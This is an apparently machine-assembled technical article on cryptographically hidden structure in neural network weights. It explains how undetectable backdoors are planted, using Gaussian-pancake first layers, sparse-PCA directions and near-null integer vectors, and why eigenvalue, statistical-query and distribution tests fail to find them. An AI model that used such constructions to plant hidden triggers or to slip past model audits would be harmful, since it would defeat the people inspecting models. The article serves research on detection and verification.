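# Cryptographically hidden structure in neural network weights, and simplicity that cannot be detected

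## Simple weights, simple functions and what it means to look random

A neural network is a function with many adjustable constants, called weights, which are set by training. Cryptographic methods make it possible to choose weights that follow a hidden pattern, have a very short description, or make the network misbehave on specially prepared inputs. No algorithm with a realistic amount of computing power can distinguish these weights from weights without such properties. Work on neural networks themselves began with *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which builds on decades-old ideas about pseudorandom numbers and the lengths of computer programs.

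A program can generate a million untrained 8-bit weights, 8 million bits in all, by drawing a 256-bit random seed and stretching it with a standard cryptographic generator. Anyone who has the seed can describe the whole list in a few thousand bits, consisting of the seed, the generator's code and the number of bits to print. Without the seed, no efficient test can distinguish the weights from random bits, provided the generator is secure. Ones and zeros are about equally common, as are all the byte values, and file compressors can't shrink the file.

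Researchers already use constructions like this to store and send networks compactly. In neuroevolution, where a program improves networks by random mutation and selection, *Low Rank Factorizations are Indirect Encodings for Deep Neuroevolution* (2025) describes each network as its parent's weights plus noise that a computer can regenerate from a seed. Machines can then exchange a parent's identifier and a seed instead of all the weights. *Kilobyte Models* (2026) stores networks as an integer seed and a small set of trained coefficients. Both methods use seeds to keep files small, so the seeds don't need to be secret as they do in the cryptographic case.

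### Simplicity counted in bits

The description length of an object is the number of bits it takes to write the object down in a stated code. In the plain code, which lists every weight, the example takes 8 million bits, but in a code that allows "run this generator on this seed", it takes a few thousand. People who compress networks use many codes in between, such as rounding the weights, factoring a weight matrix into two thinner ones, or confining training to a small subspace. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025) observed in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* that each such code may capture some kinds of regularity and miss others.

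Kolmogorov complexity removes the choice by allowing any program to serve as a description. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints $x$. It still depends on the programming language, but changing the language changes it by at most a constant, because a program in one language becomes a program in another when an interpreter is put in front of it, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on $x$. That constant hardly matters for a file of 8 million bits, but it does matter for a description of a few thousand bits, so "a few thousand" is only an order of magnitude.

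No algorithm computes $K$ for every object. Some short programs run on and on, and no general method can decide whether such a program will eventually stop and print $x$. The time-bounded version avoids this by counting only programs that finish in time. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, write it as

$$K^t(x) = \min\{\,|\Pi| : U(\Pi, 1^{t(|x|)}) = x\,\},$$

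where $U$ is a fixed universal computer, $\Pi$ a program together with its input, $|\Pi|$ its length in bits, and $t(|x|)$ the number of steps allowed for an object of that length. One could find $K^t(x)$ by trying all programs in order of length and stopping each when its time runs out, but the number of programs doubles with every extra bit. In the seed example both quantities are small, since the generator is fast as well as short.

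Truly random weights, by contrast, almost certainly have no short description. There are fewer than $2^{n-k}$ programs shorter than $n-k$ bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in $2^k$ of all $n$-bit strings has a complexity below $n-k$. If 8 million fair coin flips had set the weights, the chance that a program more than 100 bits shorter than the weights could print them would be under $2^{-100}$. The two files look alike, but their complexities differ by a factor of more than a thousand.

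### Simple weights and simple functions

All of this concerns the weight file. The Kolmogorov complexity of the function $f$ that the network computes, written $K(f)$, is the length of the shortest program that computes $f$ by any method. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) defines complexity separately for strings and for functions, and for a neural network the two values can differ greatly.

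One inequality links them. Given a program that prints the weights $w$, add a fixed piece of code that runs the network on an input, and the result is a program for $f$. Hence

$$K(f) \le K(w) + c,$$

where $c$ covers the network's wiring and the code that runs it. Simple weights always compute a simple function. The converse fails, and ordinary networks already provide counterexamples. If every weight in the last layer is zero, the network outputs zero whatever the input, so its function takes a few bits to describe, while the other weights can be 8 million bits of pure noise. Or take a hidden layer with 1,000 neurons. Shuffling the neurons, along with their connections, leaves the function untouched, and there are about $2^{8529}$ ways to shuffle them. A random shuffle can therefore add some 8,500 bits to the description of the weights and nothing to the description of the function.

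Someone examining the weights would quickly resolve either case, because the zeros are visible and sorting the neurons into a standard order removes the extra bits. Both cases show that the length of the shortest description of the weights is an upper bound on the complexity of the function, but not a lower bound.

In the seed example, the function is simple only in the sense that it can be described in at most a few thousand bits plus the wiring. The network's outputs vary with its inputs as erratically as those of any other network with random weights, so it would not look simple to someone watching it work. An examiner without the seed has no better description of the function than the weight file, and so overestimates its complexity a thousandfold.

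Some published measures of a network's complexity apply to its weights, and others to the function it computes. *Algorithmic Simplification of Neural Networks with Mosaic-of-Motifs* (2026) uses the description length of the weights, independently of any dataset. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) defines the complexity of a function as the smallest weight norm (a measure of the total size of the weights) among all networks of a given type that compute it. Its main theorem is that this minimum grows in proportion to the function's Kolmogorov complexity $K$ divided by $\log K$. A particular network that computes the function may have a weight norm far above the minimum. Because the minimum tracks $K$ so closely, no algorithm can compute it in general, just as none can compute $K$.

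### Looking random

Cryptographers make "looks random" exact by imagining a guessing game. Somebody hands over a sample, here a weight file, which came either from a planted distribution or from a clean one. A distinguisher is an algorithm that receives the sample and guesses which. A very crude one counts the ones among the 8 million bits and outputs "planted" if they make up more than 50.1%. Its advantage is how much more often it outputs "planted" on planted samples than on clean ones:

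$$\mathrm{Adv}(D) = \bigl|\Pr[D(\text{planted}) = 1] - \Pr[D(\text{clean}) = 1]\bigr|,$$

with 1 standing for the output "planted". The bars are there because a distinguisher that is reliably wrong becomes a good one when its owner reverses the answer. A distinguisher that outputs "planted" on 60% of planted files and 55% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.05. One that always outputs "planted" catches every planted file and has an advantage of zero.

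Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell samples of one from samples of the other with more than negligible advantage. For example, encryptions of "yes" and encryptions of "no" under a good cipher are indistinguishable without the key, even though no ciphertext belongs to both groups. "Polynomial-time" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a size parameter $n$, such as the length of the key. "Negligible" means smaller than $1/p(n)$ for every polynomial $p$ once $n$ is large enough, so $2^{-n}$ is negligible but $1/n^{10}$ is not.

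Strictly, these statements are about a family of constructions as $n$ grows, so they don't apply to a single file made from one 256-bit seed. For a fixed size, cryptographers estimate how much computation the best known attack would take. Against a good generator with a 256-bit seed, that is close to the work of trying all $2^{256}$ (about $10^{77}$) seeds.

A pseudorandom object comes from a short secret but is computationally indistinguishable from a truly random one. The seeded weight file is the standard example. It passes every efficient test of randomness in the sense that it rarely fails one that random strings nearly always pass, since a test it often failed would be a distinguisher.

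With unlimited computing power, a distinguisher can tell seeded files from truly random ones. It runs the generator on every seed, compares each output with the file, and outputs "planted" on a match. It catches every seeded file and raises a false alarm on a truly random one with probability at most $2^{256-8{,}000{,}000}$. The seeded distribution is therefore far from the uniform one, but detecting the difference takes an infeasible amount of computation.

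Two distributions are statistically close if no distinguisher separates them well, however much computing it uses. The statistical distance (also called total variation distance) between $X$ and $Y$ is half the sum of $|\Pr[X=v]-\Pr[Y=v]|$ over all outcomes $v$, and it equals the largest advantage any distinguisher can have. A coin that lands heads with probability 0.501 is at distance 0.001 from a fair one, so no distinguisher can have an advantage above 0.001 after one toss. After a million tosses, counting heads gives an advantage of about 0.68. A claim that two distributions are close must therefore state how many samples the distinguisher gets.

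Statistical closeness is the safer guarantee, because faster computers and better algorithms do not weaken it. It also leaves almost no room for a short description. Liu and Pass prove that a distribution on $n$-bit strings within $1/n^2$ of uniform has at least $n-2$ bits of entropy, and the average length of any code for the samples is at least the entropy. A code for weights that close to uniform can therefore save only about two bits out of 8 million on average. Weights that can be described with millions fewer bits can look uniform only to an examiner with limited computing power.

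Braverman, Jain and Newman (2026), in *Optimal Marginal Mixing for Transvection-Based Trapdoored Matrices over Large Fields*, meet the same constraint with matrices that secretly allow fast multiplication. Their procedure randomises a matrix step by step. By the time the matrix is statistically random, the secret method of multiplying is no longer faster, so the matrix has to become pseudorandom long before that. Statistical closeness is possible when the hidden structure is small. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, alter a network's random first layer so that even an examiner with unlimited computing power could barely tell it apart from honest weights.

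### The assumption underneath

Claims of computational indistinguishability rest on the assumption that certain problems are hard, which nobody has proved. The weakest useful assumption is that one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. For example, multiplying two large primes is quick, but no known method lets a conventional computer recover them from the product in a feasible time. More precisely, every efficient algorithm that receives $f(x)$ for a random $x$ has only a negligible probability of finding an input with the same output.

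Liu and Pass call the existence of one-way functions the most important open problem in cryptography. One-way functions are both necessary and sufficient for building pseudorandom generators, encryption and digital signatures. If no one-way function exists, every generator like the one in the seed example fails some efficient test.

Cryptographers trust the assumption because decades of attacks on particular candidates have failed, though they trust some candidates more than others. A large enough quantum computer would factor numbers quickly, so they have been moving towards problems on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), for which they know no fast quantum attack. Bogdanov and colleagues remark that neural networks have so far not compromised any standardised cryptographic primitive.

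### Undetectable by whom

The only thing hidden in the seeded network is its short description. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only on inputs prepared with a key. Goldwasser and colleagues define it as a pair of algorithms. The first replaces the honest training procedure and returns a classifier and a key. The second uses the key to turn any input into a very similar one that the classifier labels differently. In their example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier, and the firm then sells customers the tiny changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

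A backdoor is undetectable if the classifiers produced by the backdooring procedure are computationally indistinguishable from those produced by the honest procedure. Undetectability is therefore defined only relative to a reference distribution, which the honest procedure supplies. That distribution is easy to specify when weights are drawn at random, but much harder when training has changed them.

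A definition of undetectability must also specify what the examiner can see. Under black-box undetectability, no efficient examiner who can choose inputs and see the outputs can tell the two kinds of model apart. Under white-box undetectability, no efficient examiner can tell them apart even with a complete description of the model, including every weight. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a weaker kind, for an examiner who sees only average statistics such as the error rate.

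White-box undetectability is the stronger claim because somebody with the weights can run the model and so repeat any black-box test, while a black-box examiner cannot necessarily repeat every white-box test. The black-box construction in the same paper works on any classifier and needs only one-way functions, but it adds a component that checks each input for a valid digital signature, so somebody who has the model itself may work out that it contains a backdoor. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* quotes Kim as saying that the checker might be a separate piece of Python code. Even then, reading the code does not help anybody without the signing key to find an input that triggers the backdoor. The white-box constructions have no such visible component, but they cover only networks with one hidden layer, and their proofs assume that more specific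 problems are hard.

White-box undetectability is the relevant notion for judging complexity, because whoever estimates a description length has the weights. If planted weights are white-box undetectable, any quantity that a fast program can compute from them, such as their norm, spectrum or compressed size, follows practically the same distribution as it does for clean weights. The short description of the planted weights is often the key itself. In *Trapdoored Clifford Operators and Applications* (2026), which deals with matrices, the key, or trapdoor, "serves as a succinct description" of the matrix, and the distinguisher receives the full matrix without the trapdoor.

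Cryptographers know how to hide several kinds of structure from an examiner who reads everything:

- a regularity along a secret direction, where the weights look like featureless noise from every angle but one;
- a planted vector, a particular change to the input that barely moves the network's output and that nobody else can efficiently find;
- a matrix with a shorter circuit, which the holder of the key can multiply by a vector in far fewer operations than the usual method takes;
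- a simple function inside an unreadable program, where the examiner can see that somebody has scrambled the code but cannot see how little it does.

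## A secret direction inside random weights

Random Fourier feature networks have one hidden layer, and training leaves it alone. For each hidden neuron the algorithm draws a row $g$ of $d$ weights from the standard Gaussian distribution (independent numbers with mean 0 and variance 1) and a phase $p$ uniformly between 0 and 1. On an input $x$ the neuron outputs

$$\phi(x)=\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g,x\rangle+p)\bigr),$$

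where $\langle g,x\rangle$ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. Training adjusts only the output weights $w_1,\dots,w_m$, and the classifier's answer is the sign of $\sum_i w_i\phi_i(x)$. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht proposed these networks in 2007 as a cheap approximation to kernel methods, which classify an input by its similarity to the training examples.

The first layer is pure noise, so its reference distribution is known. In Goldwasser and colleagues' construction, the provider changes only how it draws that noise and still trains the output layer honestly on the client's data. If the client demanded a cryptographic proof that the provider had run the right algorithm on the right data, the provider could supply one, unless the proof also had to cover the random numbers.

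### Gaussian pancakes

The hidden structure comes from learning with errors, a problem that underlies much of lattice-based cryptography. The task is to recover a secret vector $s$ of whole numbers from many equations of the form "$\langle a,s\rangle$ is approximately $b$, modulo $q$", where each $a$ is random. Gaussian elimination would find $s$ quickly if the equations were exact, but nobody knows an efficient method when they contain errors.

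Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, replaced the whole numbers with real ones. A sample in their version is a pair $(y,z)$, where $y$ is a Gaussian vector in $n$ dimensions and

$$z=\gamma\langle y,u\rangle+e \pmod 1.$$

Here $u$ is a secret direction of length 1, $\gamma$ sets how quickly $z$ cycles as $y$ moves along $u$, and $e$ is a small Gaussian error of width $\beta$. The task is to find $u$, or just to tell these pairs from pairs in which $z$ is uniformly random.

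If we keep only the vectors $y$ whose $z$ is close to one half, and then discard $z$, the remaining vectors lie in thin parallel layers perpendicular to $u$. The layers are about $1/\gamma$ apart and $\beta/\gamma$ thick, and in every other direction the vectors are ordinary Gaussian noise. Researchers call this distribution Gaussian pancakes. With $k=\gamma u$ as the key, a vector $g$ lies in a layer when its projection $\langle g,k\rangle$ is close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −0.5.

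Pancake rows differ very slightly from honest noise. If $\gamma$ is about 11, an honest row would have to move at most $1/(2\gamma)$, or about 0.045, along the secret direction to reach the centre of the nearest layer, while the row's length in 1,024 dimensions is about 32. The projection of an honest row, multiplied by $\gamma$, is spread over dozens of integers, so its fractional part is practically uniform, whereas in a pancake row the fractional part is always about one half.

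Bruna and colleagues prove that when $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt n$ and $\gamma/\beta$ grows no faster than a polynomial, an efficient algorithm for distinguishing the pairs from random ones would yield an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating the hardest instances of standard lattice problems. The proof uses the problem of finding the lattice point nearest to a given point $t$ that lies close to the lattice. Let $t=v+w$, where $v$ is the unknown nearest lattice point and $w$ is the small offset. The dual lattice consists of the vectors $y$ whose inner product with every point of the original lattice is a whole number. For such a $y$, $\langle y,t\rangle$ and $\langle y,w\rangle$ agree modulo 1, so anyone can compute $\langle y,w\rangle \bmod 1$ from $t$ without knowing $w$. With some noise added, the pair $(y,\langle y,t\rangle \bmod 1)$ is a continuous learning-with-errors sample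 whose secret is $w$. Solving that problem therefore reveals $w$, and so $v=t-w$. *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE* (2022) later derived the hardness of the continuous problem directly from ordinary learning with errors, which also gives a version of the result that does not need a quantum algorithm.

### How the key flips every feature

A useful backdoor should change only a few input coordinates. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore build pancakes in a small number of dimensions, scatter those coordinates at random among all $d$, and fill the rest of each row with fresh Gaussian numbers. Their Lemma 6.2 states that for any constants $b$ and $c$ there is a family of such distributions with three properties:

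- The key $k$ has $d^{1/c}$ non-zero coordinates and length $2d^{1/(2c)}$.
- Except with negligible probability, a row's projection $\langle g,k\rangle$ lies within $d^{-b}$ of a half-integer.
- For a randomly chosen key, the rows are computationally indistinguishable from Gaussian rows, provided that at least one of two lattice problems is hard for quantum computers.

One of the two problems is to decide whether a lattice's shortest nonzero vector is below a given length or exceeds that length by a polynomial factor. The other is to find a full set of linearly independent lattice vectors whose lengths are within a polynomial factor of the shortest possible.

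To plant the backdoor, the provider draws the first layer from the pancake distribution. To use it, the key-holder adds $k$ to an input. Suppose a neuron's projection is $\langle g,k\rangle=j+\tfrac12+\delta$, with $j$ an integer and $\delta$ tiny. Then

$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g,x+k\rangle+p)\bigr)=\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g,x\rangle+p)+2\pi j+\pi+2\pi\delta\bigr)\approx-\phi(x).$$

The $j$ whole turns make no difference, the half turn reverses the sign, and $2\pi\delta$ is negligible. This happens in every neuron, so the whole sum changes sign whatever the output weights are, unless it was already almost zero. If the vector of output weights has length 1, the small errors add up to at most about $2\pi\sqrt m\,d^{-b}$.

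Theorem 6.3 shows that the procedure is a backdoor if the trained output layer keeps the sum for every valid input at least an inverse polynomial margin away from zero. If the lattice assumption also holds, the backdoor is white-box undetectable, even to an examiner who has the training data. The proof relies on training being efficient and taking the first layer as given. If an examiner could distinguish backdoored classifiers from honest ones, anyone with a batch of rows of unknown origin could finish the training, give the examiner the classifier and learn whether the rows were pancakes, which the lemma rules out.

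The planted regularity is also a property of the function. For every input, $f(x+k)\approx-f(x)$ before the sign is taken, and $f(x+2k)\approx f(x)$. Because the key-holder adds the same vector every time, anyone who obtains one input both before and after the change can subtract the two to recover $k$ and use the backdoor on any other input.

### Why eigenvalues and averages do not reveal it

Spectral tests use the covariance matrix of the rows, which measures how strongly each pair of columns varies together. Its eigenvalues are the variances along its principal directions, so a planted direction with unusual variance can show up as an unusual eigenvalue. Along a pancake key the variance is almost exactly 1. It differs from 1 by an amount of order $\gamma^2e^{-2\pi^2\gamma^2}$, which for $\gamma=11.3$ is less than one part in $10^{1000}$, while 10,000 rows determine a variance only to within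 about 1.4%. Bruna and colleagues give an attack that computes the covariance matrix, but its running time grows like $\exp(\gamma^2)$. Because of this attack, a key can't be much shorter than the square root of the number of coordinates it uses.

Many other standard methods fit the statistical-query model, in which an algorithm can obtain the average of any function over the distribution, to limited precision, but never an individual row. For a guess $v$ at the key, the natural average to use is that of $\cos(2\pi\langle g,v\rangle)$, which is about −1 when $v=k$ and about 0 for Gaussian rows. For a wrong guess it is roughly $-\exp(-2\pi^2\lVert v-k\rVert^2)$. At a distance of 0.5, its magnitude is only 0.007, the level of the sampling noise with 10,000 rows. The key has length 11.3 and could point in any direction, so even somebody who knew which 32 coordinates it used would have less than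 one chance in $10^{40}$ of guessing it to within 0.5. The averages for bad guesses don't show where to look next. Bruna and colleagues prove more generally that no statistical-query algorithm finds the pancakes with a polynomial number of queries, and that the bound becomes exponential for $\gamma$ of order $\sqrt n$ or more.

### How many bits the key saves

Suppose a layer has 10,000 rows of 32-bit weights, with $d=1{,}024$ and $b=c=2$. The key has 32 non-zero coordinates and length 11.3, and every projection lies within $1{,}024^{-2}=2^{-20}$ of a half-integer.

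Someone with the key can describe each row in fewer bits. They list every weight except one at a coordinate the key uses. The listed weights determine all but one term of the projection, and the full projection must lie in a window of width $2^{-19}$ around some half-integer. This leaves only about one in $2^{19}$ of the last weight's otherwise possible values, so specifying it takes 19 fewer bits.

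Over 10,000 rows this saves 190,000 bits. The key has 32 non-zero coordinates, each of which takes 10 bits for its position and 32 for its value, for a total of $32\times42=1{,}344$ bits. The net saving is about 188,700 bits, or 0.058% of the roughly 328 million bits in the weight matrix ($10{,}000\times1{,}024\times32$). 32-bit weights couldn't represent much thinner layers, because rounding to 32 bits already moves each projection by about $2^{-22}$.

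A provider can plant more than one key. Bruna and colleagues show that the hardness result extends to several hidden directions at right angles to one another. A row of 1,024 weights has room for 32 non-overlapping keys of 32 coordinates each. Together they save 608 of the row's 32,768 bits, or about 1.8% of the layer after subtracting the bits needed to store the keys. By comparison, nearly all of the seeded weight file is redundant to someone with the seed.

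By the same bit count, an examiner with unlimited time could detect the structure. About 71 rows contain enough information to determine the key, because $71\times19$ exceeds 1,344. Fewer than one in $2^{188{,}000}$ honest first layers would fit any key of this kind. Like the seed, the structure is therefore hidden only from examiners with limited computing power.

The theorem describes what happens as $d$ grows, so it doesn't establish whether the result holds at these sizes. All the provable hardness comes from the coordinates the key uses, because the others are purely random. The example therefore depends on a lattice problem in 32 dimensions, whereas standardised lattice encryption uses 512 or more. With two keys of 512 coordinates each, the saving drops to about 0.1% of the weights.

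### When the layers are too thin

If the projections were exactly half-integers, an examiner could find the key quickly. Any $d+1$ rows in $d$ dimensions are linearly dependent, so the examiner can compute numbers $c_i$ with $\sum_i c_ig_i=0$. Taking the inner product with the unknown key and doubling gives

$$\sum_i c_i(2n_i+1)=0,$$

where the $n_i$ are the unknown whole parts of the projections. The examiner now has one equation with known real coefficients, and a set of modest odd numbers solves it. If the $c_i$ are known to enough decimal places, practically no other set of small integers does. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász algorithm (LLL), which finds short vectors in lattices in polynomial time, can recover these integers, and ordinary linear algebra then gives the key.

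Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, proved that this approach works with $d+1$ samples and that $d-1$ are too few for any method. The best earlier efficient algorithms needed about $d^2$ samples. Researchers had also proved that two broad families of algorithms, low-degree polynomials and the sum-of-squares hierarchy, fail well above $d+1$ samples, and many took this as a sign that no efficient method existed. LLL belongs to neither family, so results about restricted families, including the statistical-query bound, are weaker evidence of hardness than the reduction from lattice problems, which applies to every efficient algorithm.

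The attack tolerates very little noise, because noise makes the sum above only approximately zero, and vast numbers of wrong integer sets then come equally close. Diakonikolas and Kane, in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (2021), use $2d$ samples to tolerate some noise, but only if it is exponentially small in $d$. *Beyond Parallel Pancakes* (2021) likewise suggests that lattice methods will work only when the variance in the hidden direction is tiny. Zadik and colleagues point out that with inverse-polynomial noise their problem becomes the one that Bruna and colleagues proved hard.

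This limits how much simplicity a single direction can hide. Layers of half-width $2^{-t}$ save about $t-1$ bits per row. The hardness proof covers values of $t$ up to any constant multiple of $\log_2 d$, and lattice reduction succeeds once $t$ reaches some multiple of $d$, but neither result applies in between. If a provider tried to save a fixed percentage of every row with one key, $t$ would be in the range where lattice reduction succeeds.

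### An implementation, and what the key is worth

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built the construction in September 2026 using only the Python libraries numpy and scipy. Their main test used 64 input coordinates, a key on 10 of them and 1,200 neurons. The backdoored classifier was right on 68.8% of inputs and a clean one on 68.4%. Adding the key to the inputs flipped 86.9% of predictions, though the theorem suggests that nearly all should flip.

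The shortfall came from the choice of layer thickness. Their program used $b=1$ and took $d$ to be 10, the number of key coordinates, which made the error term $\sqrt m\,d^{-b}$ about 3.5, far too large to ignore. With $b=3$, the flip rate rose to 99.8% or 99.9%, depending on how they sampled the rows.

They then compared backdoored and clean models using six tests. Two checked whether the weights followed a Gaussian distribution, one looked for eigenvalues outside the range expected of a random matrix, and three compared the models' outputs. None of the tests found a significant difference, and there were no eigenvalue outliers. The team repeated one weight test and one output test at ten settings, with keys on 5 to 40 coordinates, and again found no significant difference.

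These results confirm that the trigger works and that simple statistics miss it, as the variance calculation predicts. They are not evidence of cryptographic hardness, because none of the tests included a search for a secret direction, which a serious examiner would try with a key on ten coordinates. The same tests also found no difference between two clean models, which shows that they raise few false alarms but not that they would catch a backdoor. Collins and colleagues say that they chose the sizes for convenience and that their results don't show these sizes to be secure.

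The control experiment points to a different weakness. A random fake key flipped 48.9% of predictions, about the rate expected if the classifier's answers before and after the shift were unrelated. An outsider who can run the model could therefore find a shift that changes the answer by trying a few at random.

Even a random shift of length 0.5 changes the phase of each cosine by a random amount, typically about half a turn, leaving the features almost uncorrelated with their old values. The genuine key in this experiment has length 6.3, about 12 times as long.

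Bogdanov and colleagues make this criticism in general form. They measure a backdoor's strength by comparing what the key-holder can do with the best that any efficient outsider can do. A strength above one means the key gives an advantage. They credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with observing that the pancake construction has a strength below one. Goldwasser and colleagues had argued that their backdoor needs far smaller changes than natural adversarial examples (small changes that happen to fool a classifier), which they put at a distance of about $\sqrt d$. That figure is an upper limit, taken from geometric results, on how far a typical input can be from the boundary of any non-trivial classifier. The boundary of a particular classifier may be much closer.

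The key-holder still has some advantages, because the key works on nearly every input at the first attempt, without querying the model, and changes only a few coordinates. But people without the key can also alter the classifier's answers. In Bogdanov and colleagues' statistically close construction, the key-holder can take any input and produce a distant one that the network maps to almost the same output, an ability nobody else has under standard cryptographic assumptions.

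### A faint direction in a ReLU network

The second white-box construction uses the ReLU function, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise. The first layer is again Gaussian noise. The network averages the outputs of its $m$ neurons and compares the average with a threshold. Training sets only the threshold.

To plant the backdoor, the provider draws each row from a Gaussian distribution whose variance is $1+\theta$ along a secret direction $\nu$ and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Only $s$ of the $d$ coordinates of $\nu$ are non-zero, so finding it is the problem of sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. The key-holder adds $\lambda\nu$ to an input, which increases the spread of the values entering the ReLUs. The average output of a ReLU whose input has mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, so the network's average rises and crosses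 the threshold. The backdoor can only turn negative answers into positive ones.

Unlike the pancakes, this structure changes the covariance matrix. Whether the change is visible depends on how widely sampling noise spreads the eigenvalues when the weights are purely random. With far more rows than columns, the eigenvalues are all close to 1. Otherwise they spread over the interval from $(1-\sqrt{d/m})^2$ to $(1+\sqrt{d/m})^2$, where $m$ is the number of rows and $d$ the number of columns (the Marchenko–Pastur law). This interval is 0.81 to 1.21 for a million rows and 10,000 columns, and 0 to 4 for equal numbers of rows and columns.

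A planted direction produces an eigenvalue above this range only if $\theta$ exceeds $\sqrt{d/m}$, which is 1 when the matrix has equal numbers of rows and columns. In that case, $\theta = 2$ puts the top eigenvalue at about 4.5, above the edge at 4. If $\theta$ is below 1, the top eigenvalue stays at the edge and its eigenvector gives almost no information about $\nu$. *Optimal Average-Case Reductions to Sparse PCA* (2019), by Brennan and Bresler, describes this threshold, the BBP transition of random matrix theory, as the point where ordinary principal component analysis stops working.

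An examiner who knows that the direction is sparse can do better. With 10,000 rows, 10,000 columns and a direction with 50 non-zero coordinates of equal size, two columns that the direction uses have a covariance of $\theta/50$, while the sampling noise in any one covariance is about $1/\sqrt m=0.01$. The signal reaches the level of the noise at $\theta=0.5$. With unlimited time, the examiner could also compute the top eigenvalue for each of the roughly $2^{450}$ possible sets of 50 columns, where the sampling noise is far lower, about $\sqrt{50/10{,}000}=0.07$.

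| What the examiner does | Strength needed, ignoring logarithms and constants | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Tries every set of $s$ columns | $\sqrt{s/m}$ | 0.07 |
| Looks for columns that vary together | $s/\sqrt m$ | 0.5 |
| Computes the top eigenvalue of the whole matrix | $\sqrt{d/m}$ | 1 |

Berthet and Rigollet noticed the gap between the first two rows in *Optimal detection of sparse principal components in high dimension* (2012). In *Computational Lower Bounds for Sparse PCA* (2013), they gave evidence that no efficient method can close it, by relating sparse PCA to the planted clique problem. In an example of this problem, each pair among 10,000 people is friends with probability one half, and someone secretly picks 60 of them and makes them all friends with one another. The group can be detected in principle, because chance alone almost never produces a group of mutual friends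 much larger than 27. The known efficient methods find such a group only if it has around 100 members or more, which is the square root of 10,000.

The planted clique conjecture says that no efficient algorithm does substantially better. According to *Reducibility and Computational Lower Bounds for Problems with Planted Sparse Structure* (2018), the conjecture implies that sparse PCA keeps its gap at every level of sparsity. The gap is narrower in a biased variant, where a test that adds up entries helps once the direction has enough non-zero coordinates. *Sparse PCA Beyond Covariance Thresholding* (2023) improves constant factors by running a spectral test for every small group of coordinates. The technique comes from planted clique, where it lowers the threshold by a constant factor but takes longer to run.

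The conjecture is a weaker foundation than the lattice assumption because it concerns only random instances, and nobody has derived it from the worst-case hardness of another problem. Goldwasser and colleagues also state their lemma too broadly. It allows directions with up to $\sqrt d$ non-zero coordinates and any constant strength, with $m$ proportional to $d$. For a direction much sparser than that, $s/\sqrt m$ tends to zero as the network grows, and an efficient examiner who compares columns will eventually detect any constant strength, so the strength must shrink too.

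A faint direction also saves very few bits. Knowing that the variance along $\nu$ is $1+\theta$ shortens the description of a row by $\tfrac12(\theta-\ln(1+\theta))/\ln 2$ bits on average. At $\theta=0.5$ that is 0.07 bits, or about 680 bits over 10,000 rows. Specifying the direction takes about 500 bits, 450 for the positions and 50 for the signs, so the net saving is about 180 bits in a layer of 3.2 billion bits.

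At $\theta=0.3$ the rows save only 270 bits, fewer than it takes to write down the key, so the weights contain a planted direction but using it does not shorten their description. The savings equal the length of the key at $\theta \approx 0.4$. This is a more realistic estimate than 0.07 of the weakest direction an examiner with unlimited time could detect, because it accounts for the search over $2^{450}$ sets.

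The key gives its holder little power here too. The honest network's average output is about 0.4 on every input of length 1, so in effect the network measures the length of its input, and anything that makes the input longer raises the average. At $\theta=0.5$ the proof requires $\lambda$ to be above 2, so the change must be more than twice as long as the input. With $\lambda=3$ the key raises the average to about 1.52 and a random change of the same length raises it to 1.26, but multiplying the input by 4, also a change of length 3, raises it to 1.60. The key does better than scaling only when the change has to be confined to a few coordinates.

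## Planted vectors that leave almost no statistical trace

An examiner with unlimited time could detect the pancake layers, because almost no honest first layer has them. Bogdanov and colleagues instead plant something that almost every honest layer already contains, so planting it barely changes the distribution of the weights. Their paper, posted in July 2026, appeared at that year's ICML, a machine-learning conference.

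### A vector that the first layer nearly erases

Their network has to meet three conditions:

- The first layer is an $m\times n$ matrix $A$ of Gaussian random numbers with fewer rows than inputs ($m<n$), and training never changes it.
- The remaining layers are bi-Lipschitz, which means that together they stretch or shrink the distance between two points only by bounded factors.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values from 0 to 255.

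Ordinary ReLU does not satisfy the second condition because it sends every negative number to zero. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01, satisfies it.

Without the third condition, anyone could do the same thing using linear algebra. With 1,000 inputs and 100 rows, $A$ maps a 900-dimensional space of vectors exactly to zero, and anyone can compute that space. Adding any vector in that space to an input leaves the output unchanged. But these vectors generally have fractional entries, and once rounded to whole numbers they no longer preserve the output. Finding a whole-number vector very close to the space is much harder.

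The provider chooses such a vector first and then fits the matrix to it. The vector $z$ consists of $n$ random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$. For each row, the provider draws an ordinary Gaussian row $g$ and a tiny Gaussian number $b$ restricted to the range from $-\kappa\sqrt n$ to $\kappa\sqrt n$, and then sets

$$a=g-\frac{\langle g,z\rangle-b}{n}\,z .$$

The inner product $\langle a,z\rangle$ is now exactly $b$. The parameter $\kappa$ is a constant times $2^{-n/m}$. In the example, $\kappa=0.00245$, about 2.5 times $2^{-10}$. An honest row's product with $z$ is typically about 32, while a planted row's is at most 0.08. Planting changes each weight by only about 0.03.

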